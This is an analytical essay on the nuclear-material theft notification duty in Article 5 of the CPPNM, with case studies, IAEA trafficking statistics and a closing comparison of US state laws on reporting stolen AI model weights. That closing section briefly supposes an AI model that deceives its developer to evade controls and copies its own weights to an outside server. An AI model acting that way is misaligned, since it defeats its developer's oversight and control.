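The 1986 accident treaty offers some evidence against this objection. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may affect them, and to give its time and exact location. Hiroshima for Global Peace counted 132 parties to it in February 2022, about as many as the amended CPPNM had that year, so firm wording evidently does not deter most governments from joining. But governments negotiated that treaty in the months after Chernobyl, when radiation had already crossed their borders, and no theft of nuclear material has alarmed them as much. An accident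 is also harder to hide than a theft, so a state concedes less by promising to report one.

A fixed deadline could also give officials a reason to delay confirming a theft, if it ran from the date of confirmation. To avoid this, the deadline would have to run from the first serious suspicion, and governments would then send more false alarms. Those are probably worth accepting for highly enriched uranium, but not for a few grams of yellowcake.

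The parties could make the duty firmer without amending the Convention. Case Lackner points out that the 1992 review conference found the original text adequate but still asked for further guidance on related subjects. The 2027 conference could do the same for Article 5, for example by recommending that a party send a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a theft of weapons-usable material. A recommendation alone would not bind anyone, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement between the parties about what their treaty means counts in interpreting it. If the parties clearly agreed that "as soon as possible" normally meant within 24 hours, a government that waited a week would find the delay much harder to defend.

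Such an agreement would need broad support, and Russia has already spoken against broad interpretations. But Article 5(2) leaves the details to the states concerned, so neighbours such as State A and State B could agree, without waiting for Russia, on a 24-hour deadline, a standard form and advance consent for passing warnings on to State C.

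## What did states do in known cases of stolen or missing nuclear material?

Iraq gave the clearest Article 5 notice on the public record in July 2014, although the Convention did not yet bind it. It cited Article 5(2) when it told the United Nations that militants had seized uranium at a university in Mosul. In the other known cases, the news came from police who had caught a smuggler, from IAEA inspectors or from the press, and no government appears to have mentioned Article 5.

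### Iraq's letter about Mosul

Militants had controlled Mosul since 9 June 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear security lapse in Iraq* (2014). On 8 July, Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations, Mohamed Ali Alhakim, wrote to the Secretary-General about nuclear material at the city's university. His letter, published as the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 July 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2014), invokes "paragraph 2 of article V" of the Convention. It lists 39.6 kilograms of uranium compounds and 125 grams of thorium compounds, which the university's chemists and earth scientists had used in small amounts for research. Alhakim warned that terrorists could use the material or smuggle it abroad, and asked other countries for help.

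Iraq had joined the Convention one day earlier, on 7 July, but the Convention did not come into force for Iraq until 6 August, according to the IAEA's factsheet on the country. The ambassador therefore sent the letter 29 days before Iraq had any duty to send it. If the duty had applied, the 29 days between the fall of Mosul and the letter would have been a long time for "as soon as possible". The government may not have known at first what had happened to the university's stores, but it knew on 9 June that it could no longer guard them.

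Iraq asked the UN to circulate the letter as a Security Council document and did not try to pick out the states concerned. This made the warning available to every UN member, including Iran and Syria, two neighbours that were not parties to the Convention at the time.

The letter gives the weight of each batch to the gram but does not specify whether the uranium was natural, depleted or enriched, so a reader could not tell how much of it counted as nuclear material. The IAEA told World Nuclear News that it knew of Iraq's notification to the UN and was "seeking further details", which suggests that Iraq had not sent the Agency a fuller account.

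Nobody abroad seems to have treated the loss as an emergency. The IAEA believed the material was low-grade and posed no significant risk. Nextgov's *State Department Downplays Extremist Seizure of Low-Grade Uranium in Iraq* (2014) reports that the American State Department referred reporters to the IAEA's statement, and that independent specialists thought the uranium unsuitable even for a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material.

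Iraq also had little to lose by being open. The fall of Mosul was already public, and the government wanted foreign support against the militants, so an alarming letter served its interests. The case shows that officials could write a usable Article 5 notice in about a page during a war, but it is poor evidence that a government would send one about a theft it could still hide.

### Three seizures in Georgia

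Smugglers usually carry uranium that no government has reported missing. In 2003, 2006 and 2010, Georgian authorities caught people with highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235.

The first and largest seizure was in June 2003, when a man tried to take 170 grams of uranium across the border between Georgia and Armenia. The IAEA later listed the case in its trafficking figures. *Uranium Smuggling Case* (Sokova, Potter and Chuen, 2007) cites reports that the man was an Armenian who had obtained the uranium in Vladikavkaz, a Russian city just north of Georgia.

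The second seizure is the best documented. A Georgian undercover agent posed as the representative of a Muslim man from a "serious organization" and persuaded a Russian citizen, Oleg Khintsagov, to bring a sample to Tbilisi. The authorities arrested Khintsagov and three Georgian accomplices on 1 February 2006. Newspapers reported that they had 100 grams, but Georgia later told the IAEA that the amount was 79.5 grams, enriched to 89 per cent. Khintsagov had been looking for a buyer for two or three kilograms.

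Georgia told Russia about the case within about two weeks. The Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Remains in Denial Regarding Existence of Nuclear Bazaar* cites a confidential letter that Russia's security service, the FSB, sent to Georgia in May 2006, a copy of which was later faxed from Tbilisi. According to the letter, Georgia briefed Russian officials and supplied samples on 15 and 17 February. The FSB confirmed that Khintsagov lived in North Ossetia, the Russian region around Vladikavkaz, and that a cousin had worked for customs there. It also concluded that the Russian nuclear industry could have made the uranium about ten years earlier, but did not determine where.

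Georgia reported the seizure to the IAEA's ITDB much later, in January 2007, almost a year after the arrests, according to UN News (2007). On 25 January, after *The New York Times* had published the story, the IAEA's spokeswoman said that the Agency was aware of the case and expected "formal notification from Georgian authorities soon", according to Dawn's *IAEA warns of illicit material*. The IAEA's *Georgian Authorities Report Seized Illicit Nuclear Material* begins by attributing the news to the Associated Press and mentions Georgia's own report in a bracketed note.

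None of this broke the Convention. Georgia joined on 7 September 2006, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Membership of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2015), so the duty to inform began to bind it only that October. Even parties have to tell the IAEA only where "appropriate". Georgia still did roughly what Article 5 requires of a country that finds stolen uranium by contacting the state that had most likely lost it. It had practical reasons to do so, since only Russia could compare the sample with Russian production records, and the rest of Khintsagov's uranium, if it existed, was probably in Russia.

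The cooperation soon went wrong. Georgia complained that Russia had given it too little help, and in January 2007 its interior minister made the case public. Bellona (2007) reported that Russia called the announcement a provocation. An official at a Russian research institute said that the sample had been too small for a full analysis and that Georgia had ignored a request for more. The FSB's letter contains no such request. Russia's Prosecutor-General then asked Georgia for documents to consider opening a criminal case, eight months after the FSB had written up its findings. The prosecutor may have needed formal papers, or the FSB may not have shared its findings within its own government.

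Sokova and colleagues thought it was unclear whether anyone had tried to recover the two kilograms that Khintsagov had reportedly left in Vladikavkaz. The two governments had accused each other of playing politics, and a warning sent in February 2006 was not enough to offset that.

The Convention did bind Georgia by the time of the third seizure. In March 2010 two men, Tonoyan and Ohanyan, brought 18 grams of uranium enriched to almost 90 per cent to a Tbilisi hotel room, where they met an undercover buyer. That November, The Moscow Times (2010) reported that they had hidden the uranium in a cigarette packet and that radiation detectors an American programme had supplied for the Armenian border had apparently missed it. Both men pleaded guilty at a closed hearing. Since the uranium had come through Armenia, Article 5(2)(a) now required Georgia to consider Armenia a state concerned, and probably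 Russia too if the material resembled the earlier batches.

Georgia has also lost uranium of its own. In 1997 an inventory at a physics institute in Sukhumi found that about two kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium had disappeared during several years of armed conflict. Sukhumi is the capital of Abkhazia, a breakaway region outside the Georgian government's control. Ten years later, according to Sokova and colleagues, Georgia had still not reported the loss to the IAEA. The missing amount is more than seven times the total from the three Georgian seizures. Georgia was not a party to the CPPNM in 1997, and the convention's 1979 text would not clearly have covered uranium that was "missing" rather than stolen.

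### Moldova and the uranium nobody had missed

In the 2011 Moldovan case, unlike the 2006 Georgian one, both the country that seized the material and the suspected country of origin were parties to the CPPNM. On 27 June 2011 police in Chisinau, the capital, arrested six people who were trying to sell highly enriched uranium and seized 4.4 grams, which the sellers had offered as a sample for 420,000 euros, according to The Moscow Times (2011). The sellers claimed to have another nine kilograms and some plutonium. The IAEA reported that the case led to three convictions.

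The sample mattered because investigators had seen others like it. In May 1999 a Bulgarian border guard searched a car on its way to Romania and found a lead container of uranium inside an air compressor. In July 2001 French police found another in a van in Paris. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2015 that all three containers had the same packaging, and that American and French scientists had traced the uranium to one stockpile. Officials believed it came from Mayak, a closed nuclear site in the Ural mountains. An American laboratory calculated that the Bulgarian sample was produced in the autumn of 1993.

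American intelligence officials told the Center that thieves had probably taken enough for a bomb, though police have found only a few grams. Smugglers have reason to exaggerate their stock, and accounts of the amount in this case differ. A Moldovan investigator spoke of ten kilograms in total, while the country's supreme court referred to a plan to sell one kilogram. But matching samples found over twelve years suggest that somebody had a supply to draw on.

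Moldova turned first to the United States. The American embassy advised the police before the arrests, and FBI agents then flew the uranium to a laboratory in California. Moldova also asked Russia several times for information about the group's alleged leader, a former Russian colonel who had reportedly fled there. "We didn't get any answers," a senior Moldovan police officer told the Center. Russia had also refused to acknowledge that any of its material was missing.

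The Convention bound both Moldova and Russia in 2011, but the known requests make it harder to argue that Russia breached Article 5. A question about a suspect fits more naturally under Article 13, which covers help with criminal proceedings, than under the duty to help recover stolen material. To show a breach of Article 5(2), Moldova would need evidence that it had asked for help with recovery, or that Russia knew of a theft and thought it concerned Moldova.

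### Why the country of origin may stay silent

Russia may not have known about the thefts. An American official told the Center for Public Integrity that some Russian nuclear sites in the early 1990s had no seals, no badge systems and no computerised record of how much material they held. A site like that can lose uranium without its records showing a shortage.

Two thefts from a fuel plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, show how a government could fail to discover a theft and so fail to report it. In 1994 a machinist took about three kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out through the front gate, hidden in a pair of protective gloves. A relative, a butcher in St Petersburg, kept it in a jar in the refrigerator while looking for buyers at open-air markets. That year a metalworker at the plant, Vladimir Luzgachev, also carried out 1.7 kilograms in a bag of apples. The security service caught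 Luzgachev only in June 1995, after it learned of the search for a buyer. If he had been more patient, the government might never have discovered the theft.

The material may also have been military, which would put it outside the Convention. Mayak made the fuel for the Soviet Union's first nuclear warheads and for its naval reactors. Only Russia could settle whether the samples came from one of those programmes, because it holds the relevant records.

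Another possibility is that Russia knew of a theft of civilian uranium and hid it. This is harder to dismiss because Russia issued public denials in 2007, after the FSB had concluded that the Georgian sample could be Russian. The denials do not prove it, since the FSB had not identified a plant or a date, and saying that the uranium "could have been produced" in Russia does not admit that it was stolen there.

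The Center published a list by the researcher Lyudmila Zaitseva of 19 seizures of highly enriched uranium or plutonium from 1992 to 2011. The IAEA had confirmed all 13 seizures outside Russia, but only two of the six inside. According to NTI's *Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*, the Agency's database includes an incident only if the state in question has reported or confirmed it. Countries seem to find it easier to tell the IAEA about seizing another country's nuclear material than about losing material from their own plants or bases.

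Two of the four unconfirmed Russian cases involved naval fuel, which a government could treat as a military secret. Even so, the list fits the expectation that governments will more readily confirm a seizure, which makes the police look competent, than a theft, which makes the guards look careless.

### Ten drums in Libya

The fastest warning about missing uranium came from the IAEA, not a government. On 14 March 2023 its inspectors found that ten drums holding about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium concentrate were missing from a site in southern Libya that the government did not control. The Agency's Director General told member states the next day in a confidential one-page statement, which Reuters obtained and the Inquirer carried in *Tons of uranium missing from Libyan site, IAEA tells member states*. He warned that losing track of the material "may present a radiological risk, as well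 as nuclear security concerns", according to China Daily (2023).

The Convention had bound Libya since 2000 and the Amendment had bound it since 2016, so the duty to inform would have applied if Libyan officials had discovered that someone had taken the drums.

On 16 March the forces that control eastern Libya announced that they had found the drums near the border with Chad, according to Libya Security Monitor's *IAEA reports 2.5 tons of uranium are missing in Libya* (2023). Inspectors returned on 21 March and watched people move the uranium back to the storage site. Libya Security Monitor's *IAEA inspectors locate most of the missing uranium in southern Libya* (2023) quotes an IAEA statement that a "relatively small amount" was still missing.

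If the drums were near the border, Chad, a party to the Amendment since 2019, was the obvious country to warn. Libya does not appear to have sent a notice of its own. But the news was public by 15 March, and a notice after that would have added little unless Libya used it to explain who had moved the drums and why.

The Agency could report the loss because Libya had declared the uranium and safeguards inspectors were entitled to check it. The inspectors had planned the visit for 2022 but postponed it because the area was unsafe, so the drums could have been gone for many months before anyone found them missing. The Agency then took a day to tell other states.

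The government had lost control of the site it would have had to report on in Mosul, Sukhumi and southern Libya, and at the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant. Two governments have acknowledged this problem in advance. When Azerbaijan accepted the Amendment in 2016, it declared that it could not guarantee that it would carry out the Convention in territory that Armenia then occupied, according to Overheid.nl. Ukraine made a similar statement on 4 March 2022 under a different treaty, the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism. Hiroshima for Global Peace links that statement to allegations that radioactive material had been stolen from Ukrainian nuclear facilities.

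Neighbours at least learn from such a declaration that they should not count on a warning. A notice that names the material and the site, as Iraq's letter did, is much more useful.

### Niger and a disputed theft

In late November 2025 a convoy took about 1,000 tonnes of uranium concentrate from the SOMAÏR mine in northern Niger. The French company Orano had run the mine until it lost control in December 2024. On 27 November Orano said it had learned of the shipment from the media and condemned it as illegal (Orano, 2025).

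Niger's military government denied stealing anything. It had nationalised the mine in June 2025 and regarded the uranium as state property. In mid-December, French prosecutors opened an inquiry into an alleged organised theft that might benefit a foreign power, according to Financial Afrik.

Niger and France are both parties to the Convention and the Amendment, but Article 5(2)(a) applies only if the taking was unlawful, and they disagree about whether it was. Niger holds that its government moved its own property and did not have to notify anyone. French prosecutors view the taking as a theft in which the government with the best information is also the suspect, and so will not report it.

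France could still have had a duty of its own. If it believed that the uranium had been stolen, it should have informed the countries that a convoy from landlocked Niger would have to cross to reach a port. By then, though, newspapers were already reporting the shipment. Neither France nor Niger seems to have cited Article 5.

The uranium never reached a port. Niger moved it to an air base next to the airport in Niamey, the capital (*Financial Times*, *Niger stockpiled 1,000t of yellowcake at military base*). In January 2026 gunmen attacked the area and came close to the stockpile. At least 20 gunmen died and 11 others were wounded and captured (*Niger attack endangered uranium stockpile near main airport*). The uranium was still there in August, when a Romanian company was reportedly interested in buying a third of it (Noude, *Uranium du Niger*, 2026). In September Niger's prime minister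 told the UN General Assembly that the country intended to exercise full sovereignty over its resources (Nigerdiaspora, *ONU : le Niger réaffirme sa volonté de commercialiser librement son uranium*, 2026).

The attack raises the separate question of whether there was a credible threat of theft. The gunmen may have been targeting the airport or the air base rather than the uranium, since raiders could not carry off a thousand tonnes of drums. If Niger had evidence that they wanted even part of the uranium, the duty to warn its neighbours would have applied, whoever owned it.

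South Africa faced a similar question in November 2007, when armed men broke into Pelindaba, a nuclear research centre that stores highly enriched uranium. The Convention had taken effect for South Africa about three weeks earlier. The intruders shot a worker and escaped without any uranium, so there was no theft to report. But they were still free and had shown they could get past the fence. If they wanted the uranium, that comes close to a credible threat of theft.

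### The stolen lorry in Mexico

Mexico reported a stolen radioactive source to the IAEA far faster than Georgia reported its 2006 seizure. On 2 December 2013, thieves near Mexico City stole a lorry carrying a cobalt-60 source from a hospital in Tijuana to a radioactive waste store. Mexico informed the IAEA, which announced the theft on 4 December and warned that the source could be extremely dangerous to anyone who removed it from its shielding. The Mexican authorities found the source that same day, outside its protective container.

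Mexico had been a party to the Convention since 1988, but Article 5 does not cover cobalt-60. The government still had a strong reason to publicise the theft. The thieves probably wanted the lorry and did not know what was in it, and a public warning could stop them or a passer-by from touching the source.

Governments have less reason to hurry when uranium is stolen, because it is less likely to injure whoever finds it and the thief usually knows what it is.

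### Who reported what

| Case | Material | How it came to light | Earliest known notice to another state or international body | Did the Convention bind the state then? | Article 5 cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2006 | 79.5 g of highly enriched uranium | Police sting | To Russia, within about two weeks | No | Not known |
| Georgia, 2010 | 18 g of highly enriched uranium | Police sting | To the IAEA, date not public | Yes | Not known |
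| Moldova, 2011 | 4.4 g of highly enriched uranium | Police sting | To the United States, before the arrests | Yes | Not known |
| Mexico, 2013 | Cobalt-60 source | Theft of a lorry | To the IAEA, within two days | Yes, but not for cobalt-60 | No |
| Iraq, 2014 | 39.6 kg of uranium compounds | Militants took the city | To the United Nations, after 29 days | No | Yes |
| Libya, 2023 | 2.5 tonnes of uranium concentrate | IAEA inspection | From the IAEA to its members, the next day | Yes | Not known |
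| Niger, 2025 | About 1,000 tonnes of uranium concentrate | Press reports | None known | Yes | Not known |

Governments told other states about the material when they needed something from those states. Iraq wanted support against the militants, Georgia wanted Russia to trace its sample, and Moldova wanted the use of an American laboratory. Being bound by the Convention at the time seems to have made little difference. Iraq sent its letter before it had to, and Georgia promptly approached Russia in 2006, eight months before the duty applied to it.

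These cases are not a fair sample, because they became public through a successful sting, a leaked document or a government that wanted attention. How quickly Georgia approached Russia is public only because somebody in Tbilisi sent a journalist the FSB's letter. If a quiet call between two neighbouring states led to the recovery of stolen uranium, Article 5 would have worked as intended, but the case might never appear in any list.

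Each seizure proves that uranium had left a store somewhere, and there is no public sign that the country of origin had warned anybody first. If the laboratory's dating is right and the three matching samples came from the same production run, the uranium seized in Chisinau was nearly eighteen years old and had perhaps been on the black market for most of that time. Throughout those years, Russia was obliged to report any theft of civilian uranium that it knew of and thought concerned another state. If the plant never noticed the loss, a 24-hour reporting deadline would not have helped.

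## How often have states used the duty, and how can anyone tell?

Nobody publishes a count of Article 5 notices. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* counts the contacts parties have named, the laws they have reported and the incidents in the agency's database, but not the warnings governments have sent each other. Neither the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* nor the *Outcome Document* of the 2022 review conference gives a figure. Some of the 83 national statements at that conference and some papers on the password-protected NUSEC site may mention individual warnings.

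A complete count may not exist, even in confidential records. A government that warns only its neighbour does not have to send the IAEA a copy, so the Agency could count only the notices that governments chose to share with it. Court verdicts are easier to count, because Article 14(2) requires the prosecuting state to send them to the IAEA.

There is no count of how often states have used the duty, but Iraq cited Article 5 in its 2014 letter, and other governments may have sent warnings that never became public.

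### The nearest thing to a count

The IAEA set up the ITDB in 1995, with records going back to 1993. Each participating state names a contact, who reports incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material is out of official control. The database covers thefts, smuggling, radioactive sources lost by hospitals, contaminated scrap metal, and hoaxes in which a seller passes off something harmless as uranium.

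Reporting is voluntary, and 145 states take part. According to Nuclear Engineering International, these states have full access to the data, while Interpol, the World Customs Organization and the UN's drugs and crime office have limited access. Everyone else gets a fact sheet with totals. The 2019 edition (IAEA, 2019) lists Iran, Malaysia and Venezuela as participants, although none has joined the CPPNM.

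| Incidents reported to the ITDB, 1993 to 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 4,626 | 100% |
| **By intent** | | |
| Trafficking or malicious use, confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Unknown | 1,120 | 24% |
| No trafficking or malicious use, confirmed or likely | 3,147 | 68% |
| **By material** | | |
| Nuclear material | About 650 | 14% |
| Other radioactive material | About 2,780 | 60% |
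| Contaminated or other material | About 1,200 | 26% |

The shares by material come from Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), and the numbers beside them are calculated from those shares. The total includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, and the IAEA has confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4 per cent of them, or fewer than 30.

In 2025, 34 states reported 236 incidents. The year before, 32 states had reported 147, according to Global Issues' *Alarming trends in nuclear material trafficking highlight urgent security gaps*. The IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), so it does not mean that security was worse in 2025.

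The annual totals depend on governments' reporting habits as well as on what thieves do. In 2006, a change in one country's reporting practice caused a visible jump in the worldwide figure. The number of states reporting incidents in a year has fallen by about a third since 2018, when 49 did, even though seven more states have joined. A state that reports nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have reported them yet.

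Some coverage of the latest figures misstates how many thefts of nuclear material remain unresolved. The IAEA's press release, reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Database* (2026), says that the material is still missing in more than 59 per cent of thefts during transport, but inserts "about 400 incidents" mid-sentence. Environment Africa Magazine took this to mean that over 400 thefts were unresolved.

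Almost 55 per cent of the 730 thefts, or about 400, happened during transport. The material is still missing in roughly 59 per cent of those, or about 240 cases. Most of the 240 probably involve industrial sources, not nuclear material.

### Can an ITDB report replace a notice?

A report to the ITDB and a notice under Article 5 may describe the same theft, but they have different purposes.

| | Article 5 notice of a theft | ITDB report |
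|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for parties | No |
| Main purpose | Recovering or protecting the material | Sharing information and spotting trends |
| Who receives it? | States that appear to be concerned, and the IAEA where appropriate | The IAEA, which informs participating states |
| How soon? | As soon as possible | Often after an investigation |
| Does it cover a credible threat? | Yes | Not normally, as the database records confirmed incidents |
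| Which material? | Nuclear material in peaceful use | Any nuclear or other radioactive material |

A government could still argue that an ITDB report fulfils its duty, since Article 5(2)(a) does not specify a channel. An IAEA official told Power Technology that the shared information helps countries retrieve lost or stolen material. If State A filed a report within hours of discovering a theft, and State B's contact read it that evening, State B would have a usable warning.

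The argument fails if the report arrives late, as many do. The IAEA said in 2019 that incidents can take time to investigate fully, and it expected its totals for 2017 and 2018 to rise as more reports came in. Georgia took almost a year to report its 2006 seizure.

The country that needs the warning may not take part in the ITDB either. In 2021 Tajikistan reported the theft of 133 tablets containing uranium dioxide, which the thieves may have planned to sell there or in Afghanistan, according to UN Geneva's *Nuclear terror threat has never been so high* (2026). Afghanistan was not listed as an ITDB participant at the end of 2018. Unless it had joined by the time of the theft, a report to the database would not have reached its government. UN Geneva does not say whom Tajikistan told.

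An ITDB report is a better substitute for informing the IAEA than for warning a neighbouring state, because the IAEA receives the report directly. To warn a neighbour, a government should telephone first and file the report afterwards.

### How often does the duty apply?

The ITDB figures allow a rough estimate of how often a state has had something to report under Article 5. If nuclear material accounts for 14 per cent of thefts, as it does of all incidents, there have been about 100 thefts or attempted thefts of it since 1993, or about three a year.

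That is probably too high. Most of the lost and stolen items in the database are radioactive sources, so nuclear material probably makes up less than 14 per cent of thefts. The ITDB also defines nuclear material more broadly than the Convention does, to include thorium and depleted uranium. And some of the thefts were probably too small or too far from a border to concern another state.

On the other hand, the estimate leaves out thefts that governments never discovered or chose not to report. It also leaves out most credible threats and police seizures of uranium stolen in another country. The most serious cases involve highly enriched uranium or plutonium. According to the 2019 fact sheet, states reported 18 such incidents between 1993 and 2018, or about two every three years, in which trafficking was confirmed, likely or impossible to rule out. That count excludes plutonium in neutron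 sources and smoke detectors.

A reasonable guess is therefore that at most a few cases a year worldwide give a government reason to consider an Article 5 notice, and some years may have none. All 20 thefts reported for 2024 involved radioactive sources, and none of that year's three trafficking incidents involved plutonium, highly enriched uranium or an attempt to cross a border.

Nobody can say how many of these occasions led to a warning. The public record contains one notice that cites Article 5, from Iraq, and a few messages that served the same purpose without citing it. The number since 1987 could be between a handful and a hundred or so.

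Four things could explain such a thin record: few thefts qualify, governments keep their warnings confidential, they send them under other arrangements, or they breach the duty. The scarcity of qualifying thefts and the use of other arrangements probably explain most of it. Confidentiality explains some of the rest. The evidence for breaches is weak, though a successful breach would leave little evidence.

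### Few thefts qualify

The ITDB figures support this explanation best. Nuclear material accounts for about one incident in seven, and the IAEA reports a long-term decline in such incidents. Thieves often take a device for its resale or scrap value without caring about the radioactive source inside. Police have seized kilograms of potentially weapons-usable material only a few times, most recently in 1994. Most other seizures have involved grams.

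Even so, the duty should have produced more than one public notice in almost forty years. Tajikistan's stolen tablets, for example, would count as nuclear material unless the uranium in them was depleted. The IAEA notes that some samples seized from smugglers seemed to come from larger unsecured stockpiles.

The countries of origin may never have discovered those thefts. The scrap metal trade provides further evidence of poor records. Between 2009 and 2014, states reported several shipments of scrap metal contaminated with enriched uranium. Most of this contamination was probably accidental, so Article 5 would not apply, but it shows that enriched uranium can leave a site without anyone raising the alarm.

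### Warnings stay confidential

Article 6 protects warnings sent in confidence, so a warning that led to an unpublicized arrest might leave no public record. Georgia's 2006 briefing to Russia stayed secret for months.

The notices are confidential, so outsiders don't see them, but the IAEA could still publish a total. It already publishes how many reports the ITDB receives each year, although those reports are confidential too. For Article 5, it could ask each party how many warnings it had sent and received, and publish only the sum. Some governments would probably reply, since 28 parties answered Lazarev and Fisher's survey about cooperation under the Amendment. The parties could request such a count at their conference in April 2027.

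The *Outcome Document* of the 2022 conference contains a small clue that states may have rarely used the duty. For three of the four working sessions, it records that the parties exchanged views or experiences, including the challenges they had met. It mentions no such exchange for the session on Articles 5 and 6. The delegates may have discussed real warnings and left them out because they were sensitive, but they could have acknowledged the discussion in one sentence without revealing details, as they did for the other sessions.

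### Warnings go out under other arrangements

A government that discovers a theft will usually contact people it already knows. A police officer's call to a colleague abroad can fulfil the duty even if neither has heard of the Convention, so states may have given some of the apparently missing notices without labelling them as notices under Article 5.

Governments can also send a warning under the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2005, three months before the CPPNM Amendment. Its Article 7 requires a party that learns of a crime under the treaty, or of preparations for one, to take appropriate measures to inform "without delay" the states that have grounds to prosecute it. Each party must also name a contact for these messages. That contact must be reachable at all times, a requirement that Article 5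 of the CPPNM does not include.

The terrorism convention covers all radioactive material, including the cobalt-60 that Article 5 leaves out. But its main crimes depend on intent. Possessing radioactive material is a crime only if the person means to kill or seriously injure people, or to cause substantial damage to property or the environment. The thieves who took the Mexican lorry apparently had no such plan. Most smugglers don't either, since the motive is usually money in the cases where the IAEA knows it. The treaty would therefore require a warning about a terrorist cell with a stolen source, but often not about a technician who steals uranium to sell it. It also lets a state withhold information on much the same grounds as Article 6 of the CPPNM.

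United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, including states such as Iran and Egypt that have not joined the CPPNM. It aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Governments must account for nuclear material, guard it and police their borders against smuggling. The resolution also calls on them to tell a committee what laws and controls they have introduced, and to cooperate against trafficking. It does not require a government to tell anyone about a particular theft, so the missing notices are unlikely to be in the committee's files.

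Less formal arrangements have declined. NTI (2025) reports that the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership led by the United States and Russia, is suspended because the two countries could no longer lead it together. Another forum, the Nuclear Security Contact Group, is "moribund". These bodies mainly helped officials compare practices and get to know each other, so their decline may not have caused any state to miss a warning yet. But it leaves officials with fewer personal contacts abroad, which could make the formal channels more important.

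### Governments break the duty

The best evidence for this explanation is the uranium that police have seized from smugglers without any known warning from the country of origin. But an unreported theft is a breach only if the government knew about it, the material was in peaceful use, another state appeared to be concerned, and no exception in Article 6 covered the whole warning. Public evidence does not establish all four conditions for any known case.

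Two American arms-control groups consider the IAEA's advisory visits an important way to make up for the lack of inspections, according to a summary of their report in Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2019* (2019). The IAEA had conducted 108 of these visits in 63 countries by the end of 2024. But a government that had hidden a theft could choose not to invite the experts, or invite them to look at its fences without telling them about the theft.

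## Who must be told today when AI model weights are stolen?

A government can warn other countries about stolen AI model weights only if it knows of the theft, and it will usually have to learn of it from the frontier developer whose weights were stolen. American state laws generally require the developer to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The European Union's code of practice calls for a report within five days even if nobody is harmed, but the code is voluntary. No treaty appears to require a government that receives such a report to tell another country.

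### American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The theft of a model's weights counts as one if it "results in death or bodily injury".

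Suppose an intruder copies a Californian developer's best model in March. In August, a gang in another country uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer doesn't have to report the theft to California in March, even if it watched the copying. The duty begins only when it discovers that the theft has led to a death, and it may never discover this because it can't monitor the stolen copy. Even a prompt report in August would come five months after the theft, too late to stop the gang from passing the weights on.

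SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A theft that has hurt nobody normally doesn't count as a critical safety incident, so this rule normally wouldn't cover it, even if the thieves were terrorists.

A theft might count without an injury in two ways. One is through financial damage, because the law covers harm from a catastrophe, which includes more than a billion dollars of property damage by a model that, for example, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. If a stolen model did 900 million dollars of damage and injured nobody, the developer would have nothing to report.

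The other is deception by the model itself. A developer must report a model that deceives it outside a test to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model tricked its developer and copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer could therefore have to report it at once. A spy's theft of the same weights would not have to be reported at once, though other governments might have as much to fear from the spy's copy.

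New York came close to a stricter rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025, as quoted by the National Law Review, would have required developers to report "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A company could have argued that a theft alone did not demonstrate an increased risk, but the argument would have been weak if the thief worked for a hostile government.

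The final version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped this wording and adopted California's condition of death or injury. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that the change brought some key definitions into line with California's. Companies benefit from having the same definitions in several states, but the change removed a rule that could have applied on the day of the theft.

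One reason to require some harm is that "unauthorized access" to weights could include an engineer opening the wrong folder, and an office that receives hundreds of such reports may overlook the important one. But New York's earlier wording dealt with this by covering only events that increased the risk of harm. Lawmakers could also limit the duty to cases where a copy has left the company.

In other respects the RAISE Act is stricter than California's law. A developer must report an incident to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also name a main contact and two substitutes to answer questions from the office or other government bodies, while Article 5(1) of the CPPNM requires each country to name only one contact.

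Illinois followed with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal, and The Paypers reported in November that it takes effect at the start of 2027. It uses the same condition of death or injury and the same 72-hour deadline, but the developer must inform both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. From 2028, large developers must also hire independent auditors every year to check their safety frameworks, including their rules for securing unreleased weights. An auditor might find signs of a theft that the company missed or played down.

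The penalties are modest. In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to a million dollars, at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. New York can fine a repeat offender up to three million dollars. A company that feared for its reputation or share price might choose to risk a fine rather than report the incident.

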